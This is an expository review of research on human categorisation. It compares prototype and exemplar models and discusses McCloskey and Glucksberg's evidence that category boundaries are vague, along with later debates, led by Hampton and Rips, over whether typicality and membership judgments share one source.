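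These results show that people can learn exceptions, which a simple prototype cannot accommodate. But people could still store a prototype, use it for most words and memorise the exceptions. It is also unclear how much the issue matters outside the laboratory. Medin and Schaffer noted that there was no evidence that natural categories are linearly separable, so a prototype theory that requires this may assume more structure than those categories have.

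### Early and late in learning

By the 1990s, exemplar models dominated research on category learning. Smith and Minda objected that the usual experiments favoured these models. The categories were poorly separated and typically had only about four members each. People saw the same few items repeatedly, so they could memorise each item and its label without forming any idea of the category as a whole. Researchers also tended to compare the models after long training, when memories of individual items would be strongest.

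Smith and Minda therefore used seven words per category and made the categories more distinct. They divided training into blocks of 56 trials and fitted both models separately to each person's answers in each block. Fitting averaged answers can make people who use different strategies seem to share one, and Smith and Minda had found earlier that it puts the prototype model at a disadvantage.

In Smith and Minda's first experiment, the prototype model fitted people's answers better than the exemplar model over the first 168 trials. Its error (the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed answers) averaged 0.49 for categories that were not linearly separable, compared with 0.54 for the exemplar model. For linearly separable categories, the errors were 0.46 and 0.54. Smith and Minda also simulated learners who relied entirely on prototypes, and the prototype model's advantage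 was about as large for these learners as for real people.

The second experiment continued for 560 trials. In the last 168 trials, the exemplar model fitted much better than the prototype model. Its error was 0.30 against 0.65 for categories that were not linearly separable, and 0.20 against 0.43 for those that were. The prototype model's early advantage was reliable this time only for the categories with exceptions. Smith and Minda concluded that people tend to begin with prototypes and come to rely on remembered examples, though with small, poorly separated categories the exemplar model did better almost from the start.

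Nosofsky and Johansen argued in 2000 that such results do not require two kinds of representation. In their view, similarity changes during learning as people shift their attention between dimensions and get better at telling examples apart. People could therefore appear to move from a prototype to remembered examples even if they relied on remembered examples throughout.

The nine cards show how this could work. If a mismatch has a value of 0.9 instead of 0.2, so the learner can barely tell the cards apart, the context model predicts 57.6% correct for the triangle and 57.4% for the circle, now in the order that the prototype model predicts. But both figures are close to guessing. Smith and Minda had also already let attention and sensitivity vary freely from block to block, and the prototype model still fitted better early in the first experiment, with one parameter fewer.

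A defender of exemplar models could question the choice formula instead. Medin and Schaffer adopted it only as a first attempt at numerical predictions. The formula predicts that someone whose memories favour category A by 58 to 42 will answer A only 58% of the time. A person who consistently chose the better-supported category could do well on typical items even with blurred memories of the examples. The comparison therefore tests assumptions about both what people store and how they turn similarity into answers.

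In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda next reanalysed 30 sets of results from experiments that used the structure of the nine cards. They concluded that exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's better performance on training items. Other models fitted equally well once they could do the same. An important qualitative result that exemplar theory predicts did not appear in the data overall. Smith and Minda also warned that the findings might not generalise far, because all 30 sets came from this one structure.

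### From cards to rocks and birds

People are likely to remember the nine individual cards better than individual birds. A learner sees each card up to 16 times, in a setting where memorising them is an obvious strategy. People meet far more than nine birds and seldom have to remember each one. Smith and Minda measured how distinct categories are by dividing the average similarity within a category by the average similarity between categories. This ratio was about 1.3 in typical experiments and 1.8 in their own. If a low ratio encourages memorisation, success with such cards is weak evidence about categories whose members clearly belong together.

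The experimenter also decides which dimensions the cards have. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that the relevant features of natural concepts are unknown and surely complex. People also learn natural concepts partly from what others tell them, so someone can know that penguins are birds without ever having seen one. Hintzman, whose 1986 theory of classification relied entirely on memories of separate experiences, gave this as one reason for studying artificial categories, which isolate learning from examples. But that isolation also makes the results harder to apply to concepts such as "bird" or "furniture".

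Nosofsky and several colleagues have tried to close part of this gap by studying how people learn to classify rocks. They first used similarity judgments and direct ratings to identify eight psychological dimensions on which rocks differ. *A Formal Psychological Model of Classification Applied to Natural-Science Category Learning* reports that the resulting space accounts well for novices' judgments. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel then taught novices scientific rock categories from pictures, varying which examples people studied, and tested how well they classified rocks afterwards. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) used a similar space to compare exemplar and prototype models directly in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*. This research has generally favoured exemplar models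 and shows that they can handle materials much more complicated than coloured shapes.

Findings about rocks may still not apply to categories such as birds. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, found that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks form "disorganized and dispersed" categories. For example, obsidian and pumice are both igneous, but obsidian is a dark glass and pumice is a pale, light stone full of holes. An average of such different rocks would be of little use for recognising either, whereas most birds look much like other birds. Novices trained on pictures of rocks have also not spent years hearing and using the category names.

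Exemplar models are also difficult to apply to "bird" because a remembered example could be either a particular robin or robins in general. In the second case, a person classifies birds by comparing them with several remembered kinds, each of which is a summary. They would then have an exemplar concept of birds and a prototype concept of robins.

### Models between the two extremes

In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results* (2006), Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms applied their varying abstraction model to the same 30 sets of results. In this model, people may divide a category into groups of similar items and store an average for each group. It is a prototype model if all the items form one group, and an exemplar model if each item forms its own. Between these extremes, a person might store separate averages for songbirds, birds of prey and water birds.

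Even small categories allow many possibilities between storing a single prototype and storing every example. A category of five cards can be divided into groups in 52 ways and a category of four in 15, so the nine cards allow 780 combinations. With so many to choose from, one may fit a set of answers well by chance. A good fit is more convincing if the same grouping also predicts how people classify new items.

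Other mixed theories propose that people use more than one kind of knowledge at once. The early research on dot patterns already used a prototype to explain people's success on new patterns and memories of individual patterns to explain their extra success on old ones. Hampton also cites 1998 research by Gregory Ashby and colleagues, which distinguishes a system that learns by testing rules from one that gradually builds associations based on similarity, and links the two to different brain regions.

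Remembered examples could also supply information that an average leaves out. A sphere halfway in size between a basketball and an average watermelon is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary in size and basketballs hardly do. Critics have used this case against prototype theory, since a prototype that records only the average size puts the sphere equally close to both. Someone who remembers many watermelons knows how much they vary, but so does someone whose prototype includes the range of sizes. Prototypes that store this much about variation are harder to distinguish from a collection of examples.

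## Borderline cases and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 experiment

Prototype and exemplar models both give an item a graded score, which they must then convert into a "yes" or "no" about membership. A penguin may score well below a robin, but people still say that both are birds, so a graded score does not by itself make membership graded.

Typicality ratings also cannot show whether a category has a sharp boundary. Suppose average ratings for furniture fall smoothly from chair, through lamp and bookends, down to cucumber. Everyone might still agree on exactly where furniture stops, or people might disagree with one another or change their minds about items in the middle, which would make those items borderline cases. The average ratings could be the same either way, so a researcher has to ask about membership separately and check whether people agree with one another and keep to their answers.

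McCloskey and Glucksberg did this at Princeton. They concluded that natural categories are fuzzy, and later researchers cite their study as evidence that category boundaries are vague. (The well-known challenge to graded categories from odd numbers, which people rate as better and worse examples although every one of them is fully odd, came from other psychologists in 1983.)

### The same questions a month apart

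For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg drew up 540 pairs of an item and a category name, such as apple and fruit. The 18 categories included furniture, vehicles, sciences, precious stones and weather phenomena. Thirty students answered yes or no to every pair, then did so again in a later session. Twenty-four others rated typicality from 1 to 10, with 10 as the most typical, whereas on Rosch's scale lower numbers mean more typical.

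Ten more students judged whether an item and a category partially overlapped, meaning that only some of the things the item names belong to the category. For example, some knives are weapons and others are cutlery, so someone could say "yes" when thinking of a dagger and "no" when thinking of a butter knife, without any doubt about what a weapon is. McCloskey and Glucksberg set aside the overlapping pairs, which left 492.

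Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, give the gap between the two sessions as four weeks, while Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, give it as one month. The difference is negligible, and either gap is long enough for people to forget most of their 540 answers.

McCloskey and Glucksberg grouped the pairs by typicality and measured disagreement, the proportion of answers that went against the majority for that item, and inconsistency, the proportion of answers that students changed between sessions. Both were low at the two ends of the typicality scale. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers the second time. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often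 changed their answers.

Verheyen and colleagues report that 17% of answers across the whole set went against the majority and 12% changed. These averages include many easy items, so they understate how often people disagreed and changed their answers about items of intermediate typicality. When Hampton and colleagues repeated the procedure with eight categories, disagreement reached about 35% at the centre of the typicality scale, much as it had in 1978, and people changed about 18% of their answers there.

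McCloskey and Glucksberg took their results as evidence that natural categories have no clear boundary between members and non-members. Only borderline items are uncertain, though. Whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture is as settled as whether a number is odd or even.

### Why changes of mind matter

If the students had only disagreed with one another, a defender of the classical view could easily have replied that each student has a sharp definition of furniture, but the definitions differ. One student might require furniture to stand on the floor and so reject bookends, while another might accept them because they are movable objects that help to furnish a room. On this account, disagreement about an item could be as high as 50%, but inconsistency should be close to zero, because each student would apply the same test a month later.

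People rarely change their answers about easy items. Careless slips could produce some inconsistency even if everyone had a sharp definition, but they should affect easy items too. When Verheyen and colleagues gave 60 Belgian students a similar task twice, at least one student changed their answer on 124 of the 132 items. No one changed their answer on the other eight, which included goldfish, hammer and swimming.

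The changes of mind therefore count against the idea that each person has a sharp, fixed definition. They also count against any model in which people settle difficult cases by checking defining features, as in the second stage of the feature comparison model. If "furniture" had such features, people would have checked bookends against them and got the same result both times. A year later, McCloskey and Glucksberg proposed their property comparison model, which has no such stage.

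Much of the disagreement, however, seems to come from lasting differences between people, as Hampton and Passanisi found for typicality. If everyone had the same 35% chance of giving the minority answer in each session, whatever they had said before, the probability of a changed answer would be 2 × .35 × .65, or about 45% (somewhat less if some items are more disputed than others). The observed figure was 18%. Some people may have remembered their first answers, but after a month that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

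People could still have sharp definitions that change from one occasion to the next. Other explanations don't involve definitions at all, and some of them would make the results much less interesting.

### Ignorance and guessing

One dull explanation is that people did not know enough about the items. This accounts for some cases. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data and found that unfamiliar items were among those with unusual results. But both of the later studies let people mark words they did not know, and inconsistency was still 10% in one and 16% for the ordinary categories in the other. (The second figure is slightly inflated because it counts switches to or from "unknown" as changes.)

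People may also know a word but lack a relevant fact, such as whether biologists class seahorses as fish. Results from Hampton and colleagues suggest that missing facts are not the main source of disagreement. If they were, people should disagree most about categories with scientific definitions they have half forgotten, but disagreement averaged only 14.6% for fish, insects, fruits and vegetables, compared with 21.2% for furniture, tools, sports and sciences. It is hard to think of a fact about bookends that would settle whether they are furniture. Similarly, Égré notes that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle although they know what it does.

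A philosopher who believes that vague words have exact but unknowable boundaries could still say that nobody knows where the boundary of "vehicle" lies. No experiment of this kind can refute that view, because people would give the same answers whether the boundary was unknowable or did not exist.

Guessing is harder to rule out. A person with no opinion about bookends might answer yes or no with equal probability, in which case their two answers would differ half the time. If people had firm views about some of the intermediate items and guessed about the rest, an inconsistency of 18% would mean that they guessed 36% of the time. The yes and no answers alone cannot rule this out.

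Confidence and speed provide a better test, because someone who guesses at random should be equally unsure whichever answer they give. *The Construction of Category Membership Judgments* (Koriat and Sorka, 2017) describes an experiment in which 21 students judged 102 pairs, some of them taken from McCloskey and Glucksberg, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Students who gave the majority answer to an item were more confident than those who gave the minority answer, and this difference grew with the size of the majority. People who repeated a task several times were also faster and more confident when they gave their own more frequent answer.

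To explain this, Koriat and Sorka propose that people decide by thinking of a few considerations, one after another, and seeing which answer these support. The considerations need not be good ones. Asked whether an egg is an animal, one person thought of eggs coming from chickens, which supports "yes", and another thought of some plants having egg-like reproductive parts, which supports "no". A person can think of different considerations on another day and so give a different answer.

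A simplified version shows how this produces the pattern in confidence. Suppose that 70% of the considerations about some item favour "yes", and that a person thinks of three and follows the majority. The person will say "yes" 78% of the time. All three considerations will agree in 44% of the decisions to say "yes" but in only 12.5% of the decisions to say "no". If people feel more confident when their considerations agree, they will be more confident when they give the usual answer.

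This account plausibly explains how people change their minds without either guessing or consulting a definition, but it explains the differences between people less well. Koriat and Sorka assume that people with similar backgrounds draw on largely the same considerations. If they drew on exactly the same ones, and drew afresh each time, inconsistency for the intermediate items should be close to the 45% calculated above. The observed 18% suggests that each person's considerations tend to favour one answer, and continue to favour it for at least a month.

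### Different cut-offs and different criteria

People who agree about what matters for a category may still disagree about how much of it is enough. Égré illustrates this with "tall". If the height at which people start to call a man tall is normally distributed around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, then 16% of people will call a man of 175 cm tall, 50% will call a man of 180 cm tall and 84% will call a man of 185 cm tall. The proportion of people who answer "yes" rises smoothly with height, even though each person has a cut-off.

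"Sport" is more complicated because people may also disagree about what to measure. Someone who cares about physical effort will accept hiking before darts, and someone who cares about rules and competition will accept darts before hiking. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call the use of different criteria ambiguity and the use of different cut-offs vagueness. They developed a statistical model to separate the two. In the model, the probability that a person accepts an item is an S-shaped function of the distance between the item and the person's cut-off, which can be written as

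P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

Here β is how well the item meets the criteria, θ is the person's cut-off and α is how steeply the probability rises around the cut-off. When β equals θ, the probability is .5. People who use the same criteria have the same values of β, whatever their cut-offs. Fitting the model can reveal groups of people whose answers require different values of β, even if the groups are not specified in advance.

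For sports, the model divided 250 students in Leuven into two groups of nearly equal size. The table shows its estimated positions for two items and the resulting probabilities for a person with a cut-off of 0 and an α of 1 (the cut-off and α are invented).

| Item | Position in group 1 | Probability of "yes" | Position in group 2 | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | −1.25 | .22 | 0.45 | .61 |
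| Darts | 0.38 | .59 | −0.95 | .28 |

A stricter person in group 1, with a cut-off of 1, would accept hiking with a probability of .10 and darts with a probability of .35. Both figures are lower, but darts is still more likely to be accepted. Changing the cut-off cannot reverse the order of two items, so a reversal between groups is evidence that they use different criteria.

Verheyen and Storms applied the model to eight categories of 24 items each. A single group gave the best balance of fit and simplicity for furniture, fruits and vegetables. Tools, fish, insects and sports needed two groups, and sciences needed three. People who disagree about whether bookends are furniture therefore probably differ in their cut-offs, while people who disagree about fish differ partly in their criteria. The larger group for fish (79% of the students) was more likely to accept whales than oysters, and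 the reverse was true of the smaller group. One group's answers depended more on body shape, and the other's depended more on whether humans eat the animal.

This is much milder than the ambiguity of a word like "bat". The positions of the 24 items in different groups correlated at .73 to .91, so the groups largely agreed about what a fish or a sport is. The groups may also be somewhat artificial. Verheyen and Storms acknowledge that their method tends to sort people into separate groups even if the weight given to effort or competition varies continuously from person to person.

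These results concern differences between people who each answered once, so they do not show whether one person can switch criteria, as the International Astronomical Union did in 2006 when it stopped counting Pluto as a planet. McCloskey and Glucksberg had suggested a similar possibility, that a word might have several "functional categories" for different purposes, such as fish as a zoologist understands it and fish as food.

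Verheyen and colleagues tested 60 students twice on three ordinary categories and three ad hoc ones, such as things to rescue from a burning house. They fitted the same kind of model to the answers from both sessions. The model assigned 73% of the students to a different group in the second session for at least one of the six categories, though most of these students switched for only one or two.

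Switching criteria is still not the main explanation for changed answers. Among students who changed at least one answer in a category, 17% switched groups for fish, 24% for sports and 28% for tools. The rest apparently kept the same criteria. Switching probably contributes less than these percentages suggest, because the researchers deliberately chose categories already known to divide people into two groups. They also found no reliable difference in consistency between ordinary and ad hoc categories (people changed 16% and 19% of answers, respectively), which is surprising if only ordinary categories have well-established concepts behind them.

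### Whether a stated purpose settles the matter

People may switch criteria because experimenters ask an incomplete question. In ordinary life, someone who asks whether a television is furniture usually has a purpose, such as planning how a living room will look or where to put the electrical sockets. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that a category seems vague largely because people in experiments have to supply a purpose themselves. Each purpose may come with a well-defined concept, and people pick among these concepts more or less at random. Inconsistent answers would then be compatible with sharp definitions, since a person could apply one definition in the first session and another in the second.

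People's purposes affect how they use words. In unpublished experiments by Braisby and Franks, people judged whether it was appropriate to call things like a chocolate Easter egg or a scrambled egg "eggs". Appearance mattered more when they took a sculptor's perspective than a biologist's, and more when they imagined talking to a four-year-old than to an adult non-native speaker.

If a missing purpose causes vagueness, supplying one should reduce it. Hampton and colleagues tested this with three groups of 20 students at the University of Chicago, who judged 24 items in each of eight categories, then judged them again three to four weeks later. One group received no purpose. A second received technical purposes, such as classifying furniture for tax regulations or fish for a government environmental monitoring agency. The third received practical purposes, such as organising a library index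 so that people would find things where they expected them.

The purposes made almost no difference. Disagreement was 18.6% without a purpose, 18.0% with a technical one and 17.1% with a practical one. People gave the same answer in both sessions about 90% of the time in every group. Technical purposes did not make people stricter. People accepted 49% of items with either kind of purpose and 47% with none. The experiment could have missed a reduction of one or two percentage points in disagreement, but it had a 97% chance of detecting a reduction of five.

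The one exception came when students classified tools and furniture for a database for department store employees. These students apparently thought of how such stores are laid out, and tended to exclude electrical appliances from furniture because stores sell them in another department. Their answers about tools and furniture were more consistent (90% and 93%, compared with 85% to 89% in the other groups), and they disagreed less about tools. People can consult a department store's existing arrangement. Tax regulations presumably also draw a line, but the students did not know where, so knowing that the tax office needed an answer did not help them.

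To test whether the students had ignored the scenarios, Hampton and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 40 new students explained each scenario aloud and spent a minute describing how they would decide. Disagreement stayed at 17% for the practical purposes but rose to 21% for the technical ones. The recordings showed that the students understood what the scenarios required. A few looked for defining features but did not apply them systematically, and many said they would go by the characteristics of the item and their own "gut feeling".

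A defender of Braisby and Franks could reply that these purposes were still too vague, and that a detailed enough context would remove all doubt. It might, but it would amount to giving people a rule. Wittgenstein had already accepted that anyone can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose. The experiments suggest that people do not usually have such boundaries in mind, even when they know what the classification is for.

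### From missing boundaries to degrees of membership

Calling a category a fuzzy set means claiming that it has no sharp boundary and that items belong to it to different degrees. McCloskey and Glucksberg's evidence supports the first claim much more directly than the second, because their participants could only answer yes or no. If 60% of people accept bookends as furniture, it does not follow that anyone considers bookends to be furniture to a degree of 0.6. Each person could regard membership as all or nothing, and the result could still be 60% if their cut-offs varied.

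Hampton and colleagues came closer to testing the second claim in a third experiment, with another 40 students. The response scale had nine boxes, with "not at all" and "completely" at the ends. The instructions told students to use only these two if they thought membership was all or nothing. The seven in between ran from "barely" to "very much" a member. Students used these seven most often for items in the middle of the typicality scale, but even then only 25% to 30% of the time. They were no more likely to choose the end boxes when categorising for technical purposes than for practical ones.

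Most judgments about the most doubtful items were therefore all or nothing, even though the students could give a degree of membership. A minority fit Zadeh's picture of partial membership. For the rest, the vagueness appears only when researchers compare different people's answers, or the same person's answers a month apart.

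## Whether typicality and membership come from one source

People waver over whether bookends are furniture, and they also rate bookends as middling examples of furniture. The simplest explanation is that people base both judgments on how similar an item is to whatever they store about the category. From the 1980s on, several psychologists rejected that explanation, holding that people use one kind of information to judge how good an example something is and another to decide whether it belongs.

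Their argument has four steps:

1. Some categories, such as odd numbers, have definitions, and people know that membership in them is all or nothing.
2. People still find some members of these categories better examples than others.
3. In these categories, then, typicality must come from something other than the definition that settles membership.
4. Everyday categories such as birds work the same way. Their members can differ in typicality without differing in membership, and an item can even resemble one category more while belonging to another.

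Hardly anyone disputes what this says about odd numbers. The disagreement is over whether birds are like odd numbers in this respect.

### Better and worse odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments using two kinds of category. Four were of the sort Rosch had used (fruit, vegetable, sport and vehicle), and four have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

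People gave graded ratings in all eight categories. For example, they rated 34 as a poor example of an even number, although it is as even as 2. In a second experiment, people verified good examples faster than poor ones, again for both kinds of category. In a third, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged that membership in categories such as odd number was not, but then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

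Graded ratings and fast responses are therefore weak evidence that a category has no definition, since both also appear in categories that have one. This doesn't show that "bird" has a definition, and Armstrong and colleagues did not conclude that it does. They argued that lists of features are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

They outlined a dual theory that would explain their results. A concept has a core, which determines membership, and an identification procedure, which helps people pick out members quickly. For "grandmother", the core is the definition, and the identification procedure might use features such as white hair, a rocking chair and baking cookies. Typicality then reflects how well someone matches these features and does not affect whether she is a grandmother.

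The theory explains typicality among grandmothers better than among even numbers. People can quickly identify an even number by its last digit, which works the same way for 2 and 34, so the difference in typicality between them more likely comes from familiarity. In later experiments with categories defined by logical rules, changing how often people saw particular instances strongly affected which ones they rated as good examples, and also affected how fast they classified them.

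Typicality can affect membership judgments even when a category has a definition. Educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, although both have three sides. Hampton notes that even motherhood has several criteria, which different women can meet, since one may supply the genetic material, another may give birth and a third may bring up the child.

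Hampton accepts the odd-number results but denies that they matter much. The properties of a prime number follow from a definition, whereas people learn from experience that creatures with feathers also tend to have wings. If prototype theory concerns categories of the second kind, as Hampton holds, the argument needs evidence from those categories.

### Robins, red apples and bullies

Osherson and Smith offered such evidence in *On typicality and vagueness* (1997). They were long-standing critics of prototype theory and had attacked its account of combined concepts in 1981. Their 1997 case rests on three examples, which Hampton sets out using M for degree of membership and T for typicality.

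Robins and penguins have the same degree of membership in the category "bird", but robins are more typical. Membership and typicality are therefore different functions, and Osherson and Smith inferred that different psychological processes underlie them.

The other two examples suggest that typicality has no maximum, whereas membership cannot exceed 1. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is an even better example of a red apple than of an apple. If it is also round and shiny, it is a better example still of a round, shiny, red apple, and one could go on adding adjectives. Similarly, the more aggressive and hateful someone is, the more typical a bully they are, and there seems to be no limit to how hateful a person can be.

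Hampton accepts that M and T are different functions but rejects the inference to different processes. Two functions can behave quite differently and still depend on the same variable. His illustration uses

f(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)  and  g(x) = eˣ

When x is 0, f is 0.5 and g is 1. When x is 5, f is 0.993 and g is about 148. Raising x to 7 increases f only to 0.999, but it increases g to about 1,097. Both functions depend only on x, even though f levels off below 1 and g rises without limit.

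This is the idea behind his threshold model, in which

T = t(similarity)  and  M = m(similarity)

Neither typicality (T) nor membership (M) ever falls as similarity increases. T rises over the whole range, while M stays near 0 at low similarity, rises through a borderline region and then levels off near 1. Robins and penguins are both in the range where M is near 1, so they differ only in T. The model does not depend on whether people compare items with a stored prototype or with remembered examples.

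The red apple is not a problem for the model either, because Osherson and Smith compare one apple with a series of increasingly specific concepts, each of which could still have a best possible example. The model needs a small addition for bullies, because closeness to an ideal matters as well as similarity to the average, but membership still rises along the same scale. Hampton draws an analogy with the notes on a piano. Bass notes are clearly not high, notes around the middle third of the keyboard are increasingly likely to count as high, and beyond some point everyone calls the notes high. Past that point, people might still judge each further note a better example of a high note than the last.

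Hampton's reply shows that typicality and membership judgments could come from one source, but not that they do. On this account, both rise with the same similarity, so an item that is more typical of a category than another can never be less likely to belong to it. To refute this account, a two-source theorist has to find a pair in which the more typical item is less likely to be a member. The robin and the penguin are not such a pair, and neither are 2 and 34, because both items in each pair are full members.

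### A coin, a pizza and a creature that changed

Lance Rips reported reversals in 1989. He asked people to think of a circular object with a diameter halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. Quarters are all about the same size, whereas pizzas vary. One group decided whether the object was a quarter or a pizza, another judged which it was more typical of, and a third judged which it was more similar to. Rips used a range of such pairs, each with a fixed and a variable category. According to Hampton, the results were as follows.

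| Judgment | Chose the fixed category (quarter) | Chose the variable category (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Which is it? | 37% | 63% |
| Which is it more typical of? | 54% | 46% |
| Which is it more similar to? | 69% | 31% |

The sharpest reversal is between classification and similarity. Typicality falls between the two, so the evidence that typicality and classification differ is weaker than it appears from the headline figures of 63% and 69%.

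Suppose quarters measure one inch across, the smallest pizza five and the object three. The object differs by two inches from every quarter and from the smallest pizzas, but by much more from the other pizzas. This would explain why people might find it more similar to a quarter. They still classify it as a pizza, presumably because they know that a quarter can't be three inches wide.

Hampton replies that a similarity model can include this knowledge in its thresholds, which would be higher for categories whose members vary less. If the threshold is 0.8 for a quarter and 0.3 for a pizza, an object whose similarity is 0.5 to a quarter and 0.4 to a pizza counts as a pizza but not as a quarter. People could learn such thresholds from examples, without a rule or a theory. The result is also fragile. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, the reversal appeared only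 if people thought aloud while they classified the objects.

Thresholds cannot explain the results of another of Rips's experiments. Participants read about a creature that started out looking like a bird and ended up looking like an insect. In one version, hazardous chemicals caused the change. People judged the changed creature to be more similar to an insect, and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. In the other version, the change was a normal part of growing up. People judged the young creature to be more similar to a bird, and more typical of one, but more likely to be an insect. The creature's appearance was the same in both versions, and only the cause differed.

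Hampton criticised this study on several grounds. Each participant gave all three judgments about a creature together and may have felt odd giving the same answer three times. Those who read about the chemicals could classify the creature only once, so they could not say that it had been a bird and had become an insect. They also agreed poorly with one another. Still, he accepted that stories of this kind may well break the link between typicality and membership, and in 2007 he explicitly excluded such cases from his defence of the threshold model.

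In 1993, Rips and Allan Collins asked people about a group made up of ten-year-olds and their fathers. The group's average height fell between the children's heights and the fathers', where there was almost nobody. People rated someone of average height as more typical of the group than someone with a common height for a child or a father, but less likely to be in it. The participants had seen graphs of how many group members had each height, and Hampton suggests that they simply read off the frequencies when asked about likelihood.

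His more general objection is that Rips always asked people to guess from very little information, such as an object's diameter alone. Someone deciding whether a whale is a fish can draw on everything they know about whales. Evidence about ordinary classification has to come from questions like this one.

### The curve in 482 items

The Princeton norms in *Natural categories* provide such evidence because separate groups judged membership and typicality for the same items. In 1998, Hampton looked for reversals among 482 of these items, from 17 categories. He left out carpenter's tools because only ten items remained in that category.

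The raw typicality ratings correlated at .89 with the proportion of "yes" answers. Hampton then made two adjustments. People had rated typicality one category at a time, so an average of 6 did not mean quite the same thing in a list with many members as in a list with few. He corrected for this by subtracting a constant from the ratings in each category. He also converted each proportion of "yes" answers into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. A z of 0 corresponds to 50%, a z of 1 to 84% and a z of −1 to 16%. The best-fitting line was

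z = −2.91 + 0.57 × corrected typicality

For an item with a typicality of 5, z is −2.91 + 2.85, or −0.06, so the equation predicts that 48% of people will accept it.

| Corrected typicality | z | Predicted proportion of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.20 | .12 |
| 5 | −0.06 | .48 |
| 7 | 1.08 | .86 |
| 9 | 2.22 | .99 |

Going from 5 to 7 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 7 to 9 adds only 13. Near the top of the scale, large differences in typicality make almost no difference to membership, as with robins and penguins.

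The predictions correlated at .927 with the observed proportions, accounting for 86% of the variation. Clear-cut items help to produce such a high correlation, since any theory predicts that people will rate a car as an atypical animal and also say that it is not an animal. When Hampton kept only the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted as category members, the correlation was still .85.

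The feature comparison model's inventors had used the clean break between birds and other creatures as an argument for defining features. Hampton found that the break appears in the typicality ratings as well. Non-birds were far less typical than birds, with little in between, and a smooth curve fitted birds about as well as it fitted any other category. Among doubtful items, the within-category correlation between typicality and acceptance was highest for birds (.98) and lowest for fish and animals (.68). In the fish category, some items with nearly the same typicality, between 5 and 6, had acceptance rates ranging from 20% to 90%.

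As Hampton recognised, a strong overall correlation between typicality and membership is weak evidence against two sources. If a concept had both a core and an identification procedure, the procedure would be useful only if the things it picked out usually had the core too. The one-source and two-source accounts differ over the exceptional cases in which typicality and membership do not match.

### Whales, tomatoes and orange juice

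Hampton found 36 items more than two standard deviations from the curve, compared with about 22 expected from normally distributed errors. The table lists some of them with his proposed explanations.

| Items | "Yes" answers compared with the prediction | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whale, porpoise and seal as fish | Fewer | They look or live like fish but lack the deeper properties |
| Tomato and olive as fruit | More | They fit a technical definition better than they fit the usual appearance |
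| Orange juice as fruit, fever as a disease | Fewer | People associate them with the category, but they are the wrong kind of thing |
| Lamprey as a fish, sampan as a ship | More | They are unfamiliar, which lowers typicality ratings |
| Refrigerator and stove as furniture | Fewer | They fit better in another category, such as appliances |

To test these explanations, Hampton had 20 students at the University of Chicago go through all the lists. They marked unfamiliar words and sorted the rest into clear members, things that were "only technically speaking" members, things that were technically not members, and clear non-members. They also marked words that named a part or an associated property, and members that belonged more naturally in another category.

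Four of the five explanations helped to predict acceptance of the 324 doubtful items. For a given typicality, people were more likely to accept items that were unfamiliar or only technically members, and less likely to accept parts, associated things and items that were technically not members. Belonging more naturally to another category made no difference overall, although it did for artifacts (man-made things such as furniture and ships). Typicality had a much larger effect than any of these, with a standardised weight of .87, compared with .11 for unfamiliarity and less for the others. Together, these factors accounted for 81% of the variation, and some reliable variation remained unexplained.

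Most of these exceptions are only weak evidence against a common source. Orange juice gets too high a typicality rating because it brings fruit to mind, and a sampan gets too low a rating because few people know that it is a kind of boat. In both cases the rating is an imperfect measure of similarity. Whales and tomatoes are harder to reconcile with a common source, because people seem to give more weight to appearance when they judge typicality and more to biology when they judge membership. The technical judgments mattered for birds, fish, insects and other animals but not for artifacts.

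One detail suggests that this apparent evidence for a core is misleading. The creatures that some students called "only technically" fish tended to be the ones that others called technically not fish (a correlation of .59). Tadpoles, sharks, lampreys, stingrays and seahorses all received both answers. If the students had shared a biological definition of a fish, they should have agreed about which creatures meet it on a technicality. Perhaps they used "technically" to mark a doubtful case, or perhaps they believed that a biological answer existed but did not know what it was.

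### Asking people about degrees

Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, explained to people how membership differs from typicality, then asked them directly about degrees of membership. Nineteen students at the University of Michigan rated each item first for typicality and then for membership. The scale had an absolute answer at each end and graded answers between them, similar to the nine boxes that Hampton and colleagues later used.

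For the comparison category, female, about 80% of the membership ratings were absolute but only 46% of the typicality ratings were, so the students evidently understood the difference between membership and typicality. They gave graded membership ratings more often for animals than for females, and most often for artifacts. About 40% of the ratings of penguins as birds were graded, compared with under 10% for hummingbirds.

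A sizeable minority of these students apparently thought that a penguin was a bird only to some extent, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that penguins are fully birds. Kalish warned against reading too much into this. Items that received graded membership ratings also received graded typicality ratings, and the students rated membership just after typicality, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

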